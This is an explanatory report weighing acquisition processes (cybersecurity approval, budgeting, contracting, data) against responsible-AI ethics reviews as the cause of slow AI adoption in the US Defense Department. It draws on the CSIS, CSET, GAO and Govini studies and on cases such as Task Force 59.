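# Is acquisition, not ethics, the main reason the US military is slow to adopt AI?

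## What does it mean to call acquisition, rather than ethics, the bottleneck?

The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration has also called the Department of War since 2025, has been trying to bring artificial intelligence (AI) into the armed forces since at least 2017, when it started Project Maven to identify objects in drone video. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 378 reported uses of AI across the department as of February 2026. For much of the time since 2017, officials and outside analysts have complained that fielding, meaning giving a working system to the units that will use it, takes too long. Many blame acquisition, the process through which DoD decides what it needs, pays for it and clears it for use, while others blame caution about ethics and law.

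The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, which also refers to the office) both leads DoD's adoption of AI and oversees its policy on responsible use. In November 2026 DoD renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. Most writing about the delays uses the older name.

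The ethics side of the dispute goes back to February 2020, when DoD adopted five principles for AI, which it set out in *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*:

- **Responsible:** personnel exercise judgment and remain answerable for the AI they develop and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant people understand how a system works and can audit it.
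- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and DoD tests its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life.
- **Governable:** people can disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

"Responsible AI" is DoD's name for the policy that puts these principles into practice. DoD's 2022 plan for the policy, as GAO describes it, is based on the idea that trust speeds adoption by overcoming hesitancy.

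Gregory Allen is the best-known proponent of the acquisition view. He directed strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the CDAO's predecessor, and then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In his *Written Statement of Gregory C. Allen* to a Senate forum, he attributed the barriers more to DoD's policies and processes than to the state of AI technology. He gave Congress four priorities: shared computing infrastructure, dedicated programs for the most promising uses, looser requirements and funding rules, and better careers for technical staff. Ethics is not among them, although AI ethics had been one of his duties at DoD. *Eye to Eye in AI*, a 2022 report from the Atlantic Council think tank, blamed bureaucracy, an antiquated contracting system and a risk-averse culture. Even Haniyeh Mahmoudian, a professional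 ethicist at the AI company DataRobot, told lawmakers that long buying cycles can leave DoD with obsolete tools, according to C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023).

None of these people sets out to compare acquisition with ethics. Allen explicitly contrasts DoD's processes with the maturity of the technology, and a responsible-AI review is also a DoD process. The "rather than ethics" part of the claim is mostly an inference from what they leave out.

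The rival claim, that ethics is the bottleneck, is also less clear-cut than it first appears. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as counting responsible AI among the "blockers" to remove. But when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed the barriers himself, he named data sharing, cybersecurity approval, testing and contracting, as quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Most of that list is consistent with Allen's argument. A commentary in War on the Rocks (2025) comes closer to blaming law and ethics. It warns that adoption will probably stay low if policymakers become "enamored with legal frameworks", but that is a conditional forecast, not evidence about present delays.

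### Two senses of acquisition

In its narrow sense, acquisition covers how DoD sets requirements, signs contracts and buys things, which is roughly what Mahmoudian meant. In the debate over AI, people often use the word more broadly to include budgeting, access to data, the hiring of technical staff and the authority to operate (ATO), which is the cybersecurity approval software needs before it may run on a DoD network.

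The broad claim is much easier to defend because it combines several sources of delay and compares the total with ethics alone. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones as a test case and sorts the obstacles into eight kinds: technical problems, culture, bureaucratic processes, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. Acquisition in the narrow sense is part of one of these. The broad sense also includes parts of at least two others, since Steckler lists poor data under technical problems and congressional funding under politics.

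Steckler notes that the Pentagon has abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, the formal requirements process that Allen had criticized as slow and inflexible. Anyone who still blames requirements in 2026 needs to show how much delay the system's replacement causes.

Testing is the hardest step to classify as acquisition or ethics, because it is a normal stage of buying a weapon and also how DoD puts its "reliable" principle into effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) doesn't settle the question, since it blames "acquisition and oversight mechanisms" together for slow early progress. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, draw a more useful distinction. An ATO determines whether a program would endanger the network that hosts it, while a capability evaluation determines whether the program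 does what the vendor claims. By that distinction, the ATO belongs to acquisition in the broad sense, but capability testing could count as either acquisition or ethics. How it is classified could change which one appears to be the bottleneck, even if every step takes just as long.

### A test for a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the step that sets the pace of a process, so speeding up any other step gains little. Allen explains the idea with a car factory that makes 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. That is enough wheels for 25 cars but only enough engines for 10. If a new AI system triples wheel production to 300, the factory still makes only 10 cars a month.

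Allen uses the factory example to advise managers on which military problems are worth solving with AI. The same reasoning applies to fielding AI, except that the factory example concerns output per month, while the complaint about DoD concerns waiting time. The natural test for waiting time is to ask how much sooner a system would be fielded if a given step took no time.

Suppose a unit wants an AI tool to sort its maintenance records (all durations here are invented). Agreeing on the requirement and signing a contract takes 8 months, and obtaining and labeling the data takes 6 more. Getting an authorization to operate (ATO) then takes 12 months. A 2-month responsible-AI review and 5 months of testing happen during the same period, so they don't add to the total. The unit then trains for 2 months, which brings the total to 8 + 6 + 12 + 2 = 28 months.

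| Step | Invented duration (months) | Total if the step took no time | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and contract | 8 | 20 | 8 |
| Data | 6 | 22 | 6 |
| ATO | 12 | 23 | 5 |
| Responsible-AI review | 2 | 28 | 0 |
| Testing | 5 | 28 | 0 |
| Training | 2 | 26 | 2 |

The authority to operate (ATO) is the longest step, but removing it saves only 5 months because the unit must still wait for review and testing. Removing the contract stage saves more. Acquisition accounts for 8 months of avoidable waiting on the narrow definition and 19 months on the broad one, which combines the contract, data and ATO stages. The responsible-AI review adds no avoidable waiting on either definition.

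That zero depends on the order of the steps and how long each one takes. If the review had to finish before anyone could sign the contract, the total would rise to 30 months, and removing the review would save 2 months. If reformers instead cut the ATO to 3 months, the total would fall to 23, review and testing would determine how long the middle stage takes, and removing the review would again save 2 months. A requirement that caused no delay while cybersecurity approval was slow can start to cause delay once approval is fast. So the step that was the bottleneck in 2023 may not be the bottleneck in 2026.

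The savings from removing different steps also cannot simply be added together. In the original example, removing the ATO saves 5 months and removing both review and testing saves none, but removing all three saves 12. So it makes little sense to say that ethics causes a fixed percentage of the delay.

Another limit of the test is that it works only for systems that eventually arrive. Some prototypes never do because nobody budgets for them, so their delay can't be measured in months.

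### The CSIS study

Allen made the fullest case for the acquisition view in May 2023, in CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*. He drew on months of research, a private roundtable of experts and dozens of interviews with current and former DoD personnel, people from allied countries and people in industry. Many spoke on condition that he not name them. He took the position of a program manager trying to get an AI system built and used, and identified six inputs that such a manager must secure:

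- a mission where AI is the right tool;
- enough data of the right kind;
- computing infrastructure, with permission to run on DoD's networks;
- technical talent;
- frequent feedback from the people who will use the system;
- a budget that carries the system beyond development.

Ethics review is not among the six. That omission deserves some weight, because Allen knew the ethics policy from the inside and people speaking anonymously had little reason to hold back if responsible-AI reviews were seriously delaying their work. The complaints he quotes are about ATOs, data-sharing agreements and DoD's budget bureaucracy.

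Allen lists six necessary inputs but doesn't rank them. He writes that failure on any one can be enough to make a program fail, and his sources emphasize different ones. A senior DoD executive told him that negotiating data rights and data sharing took more time than anything else. A national commission on AI, which Allen also cites, called the shortage of talent the "single greatest inhibitor". The study makes a good case that DoD's own processes matter a great deal, but it doesn't isolate one step that sets the pace or estimate the saving needed for the counterfactual test.

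Its most memorable evidence is a July 2022 news story about two volunteer software engineers in Ukraine who built a computer-vision tool to help an army unit find camouflaged targets. They worked directly with the soldiers, revised the tool in response to their comments, and had it in use within weeks. Allen writes that DoD software routinely takes years, even when it involves no AI. In an interview for DefenseScoop's *'It's about the DOD'*, he said that much of the difficulty "is not about AI. It's about the DOD." He added that the Ukrainians move faster partly because they face no ATO rules.

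The comparison is strong evidence that the technology was ready, but weak evidence for blaming acquisition rather than ethics, because the volunteers bypassed nearly everything at once. They didn't need an ATO or have to wait for a Pentagon budget cycle, but DoD's responsible-AI policy didn't bind them either. Testing also differed. Steckler reports that Ukraine has cut its testing and approval of unmanned systems from one or two years before 2022 to as little as two weeks, and quotes a soldier saying of equipment that fails, "we simply stop using it." A country fighting for survival with cheap systems can accept such failures. Separating the two causes would require a pair of similar DoD projects under the same ethics rules, only one of which had to go through the slow approvals.

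The study's scope has a more serious gap. Allen excludes the design of contracts and testing, though he calls both critical. The study therefore covers little of a central part of acquisition in the narrow sense, and it omits the step where responsible-AI rules are most likely to cause delays. This choice of scope partly explains the study's lack of discussion of ethics.

Applied Intuition, a company that sells to the military, paid for the study. A vendor gains from faster purchasing, so the funding is a reason to be cautious about the study's urgency. It is less clearly a reason to doubt that acquisition, rather than ethics, is the bottleneck, since a vendor would presumably welcome an end to slow ethics reviews too.

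### Whether speed and responsibility compete at all

Radha Iyengar Plumb, who formerly led the CDAO, and Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, call it a "false dichotomy" to set faster adoption against responsible use (Plumb and Horowitz 2025, *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations). They accept that worries about military AI sometimes delay its spread. But they think those worries come from misreading the safeguards DoD already has, such as human oversight and clear accountability, which exist so that people can use AI without risking catastrophe. Their own concern is the "normal, slow administrative and budget process" that they expected to hamper the CDAO after DoD moved it into the research and engineering organization in August 2025.

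Their main example is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a program to help commanders process and act on large amounts of data. It reached a first usable version in eighteen months and global deployment six months later. That is quick by DoD's standards and suggests that a program can move fast with the safeguards in place. It doesn't show that the safeguards didn't slow the program down, since nobody ran it without them. Both authors also helped to run the system they are defending.

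Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense, similarly urged the Senate to speed up the adoption "of responsible AI", without suggesting that making AI responsible would slow its adoption. Kane and Chaudhry go further, arguing that properly funded testing would speed up adoption because commanders field only systems that have passed tests they trust. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. In terms of the counterfactual test, they predict that removing such checks could delay adoption, because the system would arrive sooner but then sit unused.

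Some people who care about safeguards think they involve trade-offs. *The New Iron Triangle*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), presents speed, capability and reliability as competing goals and accuses the Pentagon of sacrificing reliability for the other two. If that is right, safeguards do conflict with speed and capability, and the dispute is over which to favor.

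In at least one case, distrust alone caused a delay. A defense official told Steckler that during the US Navy's 2024 fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because the captain was unsure about using it in combat. The update was ready to install, so faster purchasing would not have helped. Steckler attributes the captain's doubts to a lack of doctrine and training, and it is hard to say whether a responsible-AI review would have settled them.

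## How does cybersecurity approval delay military AI?

People who build AI for the military complain bitterly about the authority to operate (ATO). A senior DoD leader told Allen for the CSIS study that ATO problems "are eating us alive".

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what takes time in the approval process. Katherine Carroll, a Space Force major, studied the process as a fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper follows a hypothetical program from start to finish. A manager at the Defense Innovation Unit, the DoD office that brings commercial technology into the forces, wants to field a swarm of AI-enabled drones with Air Force, Army and Navy units. The swarm also uses raw intelligence data. Carroll based the program's problems on government documents and the experience of authorizing officials, program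 managers and contractors.

### The drone swarm's path to approval

A federal information security law requires every agency to protect its systems according to standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST turned those standards into a sequence of steps called the Risk Management Framework, and the Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets out how the military follows it. At the end, a senior government leader called the authorizing official accepts the remaining risk and grants the authorization to operate (ATO).

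The official approves particular software for particular people to use on a particular mission. The same code needs another ATO when a different unit uses it for something else. According to Carroll, program managers and vendors often wrongly assume that an earlier approval covers the new use.

In Carroll's story, the drone swarm's manager must first find an official with the authority and time to review it. No directory of these authorizing officials exists, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen, each covering an area such as aircraft, finance or logistics. The manager could plausibly approach the Air Force's aircraft official, the Army's security forces official (the drones help defend bases), the Defense Information Systems Agency or the Navy's research official. Even the right official may be too busy, and at least one real Defense Innovation Unit program faced a backlog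 of more than a year. Officials also tend to favor established programs with stable funding, which hurts the new vendors the unit exists to attract. In the story, months pass before an Air Force official takes on the swarm.

Next the manager has to find out what this official wants. The forms are on internal portals, and getting a login takes weeks or months. A cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 of its own projects told Carroll that timelines ran up to 36 months and that trouble with credentials or portals directly delayed more than half of the projects. The sample is small and comes from one firm, but her study has few other counts.

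**Categorizing the system.** The program then decides how sensitive its data is, which determines how strict the security must be. Sensitive but unclassified data can fall under either of two security levels. The stricter one applies to "national security systems", a term that officials interpret differently. The manager can't tell whether it covers a test copy of the swarm's software that contains no classified data. Moving up a level halfway through would be very disruptive, so the manager picks the stricter one.

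**Selecting controls.** NIST lists more than 1,000 security requirements, called controls, in its catalog and expects each organization to choose the relevant ones. Several hundred apply to the swarm. The manager asks to meet the most critical ones first and the rest over time. The official refuses, fearing the program will stop working on security once it has its ATO.

The contractor puts the security controls in place and writes up the evidence. Programs that build on a platform DoD has already authorized, such as the Air Force's Platform One, can inherit more than 80 percent of the controls they need. Such platforms are harder to use for drones that operate far from a data center.

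An assessor with no experience of AI sets aside one or two weeks to review the system. The review takes a month because some of the usual documents make no sense for a machine-learning model, or nobody can produce them.

A program's security file waits months for approval from an official who may oversee hundreds of systems with a handful of staff. If a document is missing, the file comes back and the wait starts again. The authorization to operate (ATO), once granted, lasts one year because the program's funding is guaranteed for only that long.

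After approval, the program must monitor every security control for as long as the system is in use. When the drones need a software update, the manager has to guess whether the change is "significant" enough to require another review.

All this produces one ATO, for one Air Force unit. The manager hopes the Army's official will accept the Air Force's assessment, which is called reciprocity. But the Army official finds the format unfamiliar, cares about different controls, and declines. The manager could appeal to DoD's chief information officer, but the soldiers need the drones, so the manager prepares a second file. The intelligence data requires another approval under the Director of National Intelligence, whose office has its own authorizing officials.

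DoD has known about the reciprocity problem for years. A 2019 DoD draft plan proposed making reciprocity the default and creating a shared store of ATO files. DoD conceded in a memo that its components often didn't evaluate one another's evidence, although policy already presumed that they would accept it. It issued more guidance in 2024 after complaints from industry. John Sherman, then DoD's chief information officer, said he wanted to move faster and "not have to basically check everyone's homework" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon issues new guidance to address industry gripes about ATO process*, 2024). Two years later, Carroll still found access to the files so restricted that officials sometimes didn't know a reusable assessment existed.

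Little of the time in her story is spent examining the software. She thinks the search for an official and the early steps take a disproportionate share of the time needed for a first ATO. Her breakdown is illustrative, though, and is based on what practitioners told her.

### Who answers for the delay

An authorizing official answers to a chief information officer, under a law concerned mainly with preventing breaches. An official who approves a system that is later hacked may take the blame, but when an official asks for more paperwork, the burden falls on the program. Carroll found no mechanism for holding officials accountable for delay. One of Allen's interviewees similarly said that an authorizing official risks more career damage by wrongly approving a system than by wrongly rejecting one.

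The other people involved have reasons to neglect security. DoD judges program managers on delivering on time and within budget, and good security is expensive and mostly invisible. Troops lose more working hours to slow or broken software than to hackers. The ATO is the official's only real leverage over any of them, so the swarm's official understandably wants everything finished before granting it.

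DoD gives its chief information officer authority over cybersecurity compliance and an under secretary authority over acquisition, so that pressure over cost and schedule can't override security. A delay in granting an authorization to operate (ATO) is an acquisition delay only if acquisition is defined broadly enough to include security approval. Congress could rewrite the contracting rules without shortening the authorizing official's queue.

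Security approval and contracting problems overlap. Carroll reports that GAO found in 2021 that three of the five weapon programs it reviewed had awarded contracts without specific cybersecurity requirements. Some contracts only told the company to comply with the framework. When the official's demands emerge later, the program has to change the contract, so a vague contract is partly responsible for what looks like slow security approval. Contracts are often vague because officials don't publish what they want.

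None of the swarm's problems in Carroll's story comes from DoD's responsible-AI policy. This is weak evidence that the policy causes little delay, because Carroll wrote the story to illustrate the ATO process and left out other reviews.

### Why AI suffers more than ordinary software

A team building an AI system with data that must stay on DoD's networks needs an authorization to operate (ATO) for its development tools before work can start. Allen gives the example of TensorFlow, a free machine learning toolkit that a commercial developer can download. Getting permission to install it on a DoD network can take months of specialist work, and that permission would probably not cover later versions.

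Models also need frequent retraining as conditions change, but an ordinary ATO covers only the current software and a planned set of changes. An unplanned improvement can require the program to restart the approval process. Teams also usually develop software on one network and deploy it on others, each with its own authorizing official.

Faster programming doesn't do much to shorten approval. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a DoD instruction that took effect in September 2026 encourages developers to use AI but treats the code it writes as "unverified input". That code must go through the same kinds of review and security testing as code a person wrote. If approval sets the pace, a team that writes software three times as fast gains little, like Allen's car factory with its extra wheels.

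The main remedy for the update problem is the continuous ATO, which the Air Force software unit Kessel Run pioneered in 2018. The official approves the team's way of producing software, including its automated tests and monitoring, and the team can then release updates without seeking approval for each one. Organizations using Platform One reported fielding updates more than 10 times a day, according to CSIS. Under a 2022 DoD memo, a continuous ATO also does not expire as long as the program keeps up the required monitoring.

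A continuous authorization to operate (ATO) doesn't speed up the first approval. Allen thought in 2023 that a program seeking one would most likely still face the usual wait, and Carroll says much the same about the criteria DoD issued in 2024. She adds that nearly all claims of an "ATO in a day" come from programs that already had automation and relationships with officials. A newcomer's best option may be to work inside an environment that already has a continuous ATO, where development can begin almost immediately, but the finished system still needs permission to run on the networks where troops will use it.

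### How long an ATO takes

Experts at the General Services Administration estimated that an authority to operate (ATO) routinely takes 6 to 18 months across government, CSIS reported in 2023. Some people thought DoD's AI applications typically took more than 18 months. FedTech (2025) reported a working group's estimate that a first ATO takes six months to three years, with delays sometimes adding more than $1.5 million per system. In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, DoD's chief digital and AI officer, said the process can take up to two years and warned that after that long, a model would be out of date before it reached its users, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*.

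Nobody seems to have properly measured how long an ATO takes. Carroll searched public sources and internal government repositories and found no baseline data for the whole process or any single stage. People also count from different starting points. Program managers start at the contract award, authorizing officials when they receive a complete file, and contractors when someone tells them clearly what to do. An official who reports three months and a manager who reports two years could therefore be describing the same ATO.

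The estimates are good enough to show that approval often takes many months, but not whether it became slower or faster between 2023 and 2026. The longest figures describe bad cases, not typical ones. Stanley also said in March 2026 that delivering a new AI capability had sometimes taken two to three years, and that he was aiming for a few months, GovCon Wire reported. Comparing the longest approval times with those delivery times can't establish that ATOs account for most of the delay, because both are upper figures and may come from different programs.

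A long ATO process also matters less if other work continues during the wait. Carroll nonetheless calls it "almost always the primary bottleneck" for program managers trying to deploy a system. She may be right, but she had no timing data, spoke largely to people who specialize in ATOs, and didn't compare the process with budgeting or ethics reviews.

The cases where finished software is held up only by the ATO are more persuasive, because approving it a month sooner could put it in the field a month sooner. Allen writes that software often faces the long wait even when development is complete. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who said that fixes for known problems were "sitting on the shelf" awaiting an ATO, and who believed that faulty software had caused a number of civilian deaths. That is one person's judgment of one episode, but faster approval would remove the kind of delay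 the officer describes.

### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Katie Arrington, then DoD's acting chief information officer, called ATOs "stupid" and "archaic". That September, DoD announced a new Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which aims to replace checklists with automation, continuous monitoring and a shorter set of critical controls. Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far, but too recent to judge. She expects it to help mainly cloud-based applications that fit DoD's existing platforms, and isn't sure how much it will help something like the drone swarm.

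Congress has tried to change authorizing officials' incentives. Its defense policy act for fiscal year 2026 mandates timelines for their work on cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and an expedited review process for products seeking an ATO, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. Officials must also give written justifications for delays, and DoD must report to Congress twice a year on its ATO decisions. Carroll calls this the only reform that changes what officials are accountable for, but it doesn't bind officials at the intelligence agencies.

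Earlier guidance on reciprocity encouraged officials to reuse one another's work. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction issued in September, goes further and states that they "will accept" standard evidence from software platforms and avoid repeating assessments. It does not change the Director of National Intelligence's authority, so the swarm would still need separate intelligence approval. The instruction also orders DoD's components to measure the whole path of software from funding and contracting to operational use. If they do, DoD could finally compare the ATO with the other steps.

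Other efforts use AI to speed up the work. Stanley's office is piloting AI agents that do compliance tasks and draft the documents. The Army's Project Gatekeeper lets companies submit code for automated security checks before they have a contract, with the goal of approval in minutes instead of months (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, said that some Army organizations wouldn't talk to vendors that lacked an ATO. This made it hard for newcomers to get either a customer or an ATO, since an ATO normally depends on a particular customer's mission. Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026, and the Army plans to add frontier AI models to it (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

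Officials have announced goals for both projects but no measured reduction in approval times. Agents that draft documents won't help a manager who is still looking for an authorizing official, and Carroll argues that most reforms have neglected this early part of the process. Gatekeeper, which began two months after her study, is a partial exception because vendors can use it before they have a customer. But checking code is only part of an ATO assessment, which also covers the people and procedures around the code.

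### The case for the checks

Insecure software is dangerous in war because an enemy who finds a flaw can disrupt a mission, alter data or disable a system when troops need it. Carroll cites Russia's combined cyber and physical attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which caused an estimated five weeks of blackouts in total. Lawrence notes that AI is increasing the danger by helping attackers exploit flaws faster and on a larger scale.

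In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended dropping pre-approval compliance requirements and making vendors pay if something went wrong. Carroll rejects this for military systems because a fine can't recover stolen secrets or bring back the dead. That seems right, and it is a good reason to examine software before troops depend on it, but it doesn't justify keeping blank forms on restricted portals or making an Army official repeat an Air Force assessment.

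Slow approval can also make systems less secure. Aaron Weis, then the Navy's chief information officer, complained to an interviewer that a three-year ATO encourages programs to leave software unchanged until it is no longer safe. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that the long process makes it harder for the company to bring more secure designs to its government clouds.

Carroll would keep the first ATO but base it on a published list of critical controls. For most systems, any one official's approval would then let every service use the software, while AI tools continually attacked it to find weaknesses. She would exclude the most dangerous cases, such as nuclear command and control.

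## How do budgets, contracts, data and staffing delay it?

Software with an ATO can still sit unused if no part of DoD has money to buy it. DoD plans its spending through a yearly process called Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution. The military services propose what to fund over the next several years, the defense secretary's staff turn the proposals into a request, and Congress decides what to approve. A program usually has to request money about two years before receiving it.

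If a sea drone proved effective in an exercise in March 2027, the president's budget request for fiscal 2028 would normally have already gone to Congress. If the Navy moved quickly, it could include the drone in its plans for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028, 19 months after the exercise. If it missed that round, the wait would be 31 months. Congress also often passes the budget late, and the stopgap laws that fund DoD in the meantime generally forbid new programs.

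A manager can shorten the wait by persuading the service that would buy the drone to budget for it before it works, as Allen recommends in the CSIS study, but this means asking the service to set aside money for an unproven system. Allen grants that the budget process keeps elected politicians in control of spending reasonably well. It also protects projects such as nuclear submarines, where a few years without funding could destroy expertise that is hard to rebuild.

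### The color of money

Congress appropriates money for particular purposes, such as research, procurement, operations or construction, and DoD generally can't spend money meant for one purpose on another. Officials call this the "color of money". A research office can't use its research funds for a major new building, even a laboratory.

DoD's organizations are divided in much the same way. Laboratories and programs still in development have research money, and program offices buy finished systems. The combatant commands, which run military operations, use those systems but generally have no research money.

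This suits hardware, which moves from design to factory to user. Developers keep retraining an AI model after troops start using it, so there is no clear point of handover. Officials who tried to combine development and operations told CSIS that others in DoD often saw this as intruding on their responsibilities.

In 2020 DoD launched a single budget category for software, and Congress approved 16 programs to try it. Congress then rejected the additional programs in DoD's requests for fiscal 2022 and 2023. Senate appropriators in particular wanted more detail on how the first programs were using the money. Allen thinks the old system wastes far more than looser oversight would, but he gives no figures for either.

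### Task Force 59

The Navy's Task Force 59 got around both the color of money and the ATO, but then ran into the budget cycle. US naval forces in the Middle East set it up in 2021 to bring uncrewed systems and AI into the Fifth Fleet quickly. Nearly all its money was for operations and maintenance. Such funds generally can't pay for research but can pay for services, so the task force bought data. Companies owned and operated many of the sensors and sea drones, ran the AI on commercial cloud computers, and sent the results one way onto DoD's networks. Because the companies' software stayed off those networks, it didn't need an ATO.

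Even so, the companies were doing rapid research and development. The task force held exercises every 90 days, and an official told CSIS that the companies changed their hardware every month and their software every week between exercises. During the exercises, they sometimes changed software several times a day.

But the command behind Task Force 59 doesn't buy equipment in large quantities. The services' program offices do most of that buying, and as of 2023 the Navy had not created one for these systems. Allen expected that creating an office, or changing an existing one's plans, would take years.

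People in defense call the gap between a successful prototype and the budget to buy it at scale the "valley of death". Companies have to decide whether they can afford to wait for that budget. The head of a large AI company told CSIS that he had ordered his staff not to pursue DoD work because a company can meet the department's needs perfectly and still "never make any money".

Task Force 59 is a better comparison than the Ukrainian volunteers because it was part of DoD and subject to its five ethical principles. Once the task force had avoided the ATO and the need for research money, development went fast, and the next obstacle was the budget. This is good evidence for the acquisition view, if acquisition is defined broadly, but it isn't conclusive. Allen doesn't describe how the task force applied the principles, and buying surveillance data raises fewer ethical questions than buying a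 weapon.

The workaround also had limits. Some work is unsuitable for contractors, and DoD severely restricts how contractor-owned systems can connect to military ones, which typically operate on classified networks. If the Navy bought the drones and connected them to its own networks, it would still need an ATO. It could seek one while waiting for the budget, but Carroll found that authorizing officials tend to favor programs with stable funding.

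Projects usually cross the valley by becoming a "program of record", with an established place in DoD's budget. In 2026 DoD's leaders ordered this for the Maven Smart System, a command platform built by the software company Palantir. Vincent reported that adoption and investment surged that year, largely because of the order. Troops were already using the platform, so this case is better evidence of how budget status affects expansion than of how long it takes to deliver a first version.

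### Govini's spending figures

Govini (2024), which sells software for defense acquisition, tried to measure the gap between research and production. It used its own data platform, Ark, to analyze spending in 12 categories of AI, such as generative AI and natural language processing. In nine of the 12, more than 65 percent of the money went to research and development.

The figures are for 2023, according to Breaking Defense's *US falls further behind in AI race* (2024). Govini's chief executive, Tara Murphy Dougherty, concluded that it was time for DoD to stop treating AI "like it is just a science project".

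Research money can also fund systems already in use, so a high share of it doesn't prove that systems are stuck in development. Project Maven had been supporting military operations in Africa and the Middle East since 2017, yet a former official described its $257 million a year as research and development funding, and a count by budget category would treat it as research. Generative AI was also so new in 2023 that most spending on it would naturally have been for research.

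Murphy Dougherty briefly addressed ethics, saying that DoD already had "a great framework" for governing military AI and should get on with using the technology. This fits the acquisition view, but a vendor loses nothing by praising its customer's rules. In October 2025 her company, Govini, announced a new DoD contract to supply its acquisition software across the department.

The next edition, Govini's *2025 National Security Scorecard* (2025), concentrates on industry and supply chains. Breaking Defense's *Nearly one in 10 'Tier 1' subcontractors to defense primes are Chinese* (2025) describes its findings on suppliers and spare parts in nine mission areas but gives no update on the AI spending split. Murphy Dougherty told reporters that start-ups' best-known wins were still largely research awards or demonstrations, which is what one would expect if the valley of death persisted.

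By 2026 there were some signs of improvement. The Reagan Institute, a Washington policy institute, raised the grade for "customer clarity" from D+ to B- in its yearly report card on defense innovation, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* (2026). The institute's policy director said the grade was based partly on stated intentions and expected funding. The report card (Reagan Foundation, 2026) still lists coordination, funding and procurement as hindrances.

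### Contracts

DoD designed its traditional buying process for hardware, but it has added faster ones. In 2020 it created a separate acquisition pathway for software, and GAO reported that 21 programs were using it by July 2021. DoD can also use "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from the usual federal purchasing rules. In July 2025 it signed such agreements, each worth up to $200 million, with four leading AI companies.

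Many buyers had little instruction in how to buy AI. In June 2023, GAO found that DoD had no department-wide guidance on AI acquisition and no timeline for writing any. The Army, Navy and Air Force had no guidance of their own either, though their officials said it would help. GAO recommended that DoD write guidance, drawing where appropriate on the practices of 13 private companies GAO had consulted, and that each service then write its own.

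DoD agreed, but GAO still lists all four recommendations as open. Its latest notes date from late 2024 to May 2025. At that point the CDAO had a draft decision aid under internal review, and the three services were waiting for the CDAO to finish before completing their own guidance. It is less clear how much this delayed any AI system. GAO was mainly concerned that DoD might buy AI inconsistently, and new guidance can add steps as well as remove them.

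GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, looks at actual purchases. GAO examined 13 of them at four agencies, including four at DoD: an Air Force chatbot, targeting software for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, the Army's Project Linchpin (shared infrastructure for AI) and the part of Maven run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. It also interviewed officials there and at the Department of Commerce, and grouped their most common complaints into six areas:

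- access to technical experts;
- rights to data and intellectual property;
- traditional timelines and contracting methods;
- requirements and contract terms;
- testing before and after purchase;
- pricing and total cost.

Linchpin officials said the traditional pattern of five years of development followed by years of maintenance makes no sense for AI. For the XM-30, vendors proposed license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet. The Army refused and is looking for cheaper terms. Any resulting delay comes from a disagreement over price, which a shorter approval process wouldn't settle.

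Maven shows why some of the paperwork exists. DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements to acquire the technology as fast as possible. Officials later found they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliveries that the contracts didn't clearly specify. They are now adding performance requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

DoD's 2022 responsible-AI plan, an ethics policy, included a remedy for slow contracting. Under the plan, the CDAO was to develop a toolkit with standard language for soliciting bids, criteria for judging AI systems, and model contract clauses. DoD was late in delivering the toolkit, which GAO reported was still under development in September 2025. Officials at every agency told GAO that they had been left to work out for themselves how to buy AI, and that clauses their agency had already checked would help.

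### Data

A system that recognizes objects in satellite images needs tens of thousands of labeled examples of each kind of object, according to CSIS. People have to label them consistently, for instance by drawing a box around every tank. Maven had 400 labelers working eight-hour shifts. Colin Carroll, a former defense official who worked on the project from the beginning, said no other DoD program was doing anything similar. He estimated that about $100 million of Maven's $257 million a year went to the development platform and work such as acquiring, curating and labeling data.

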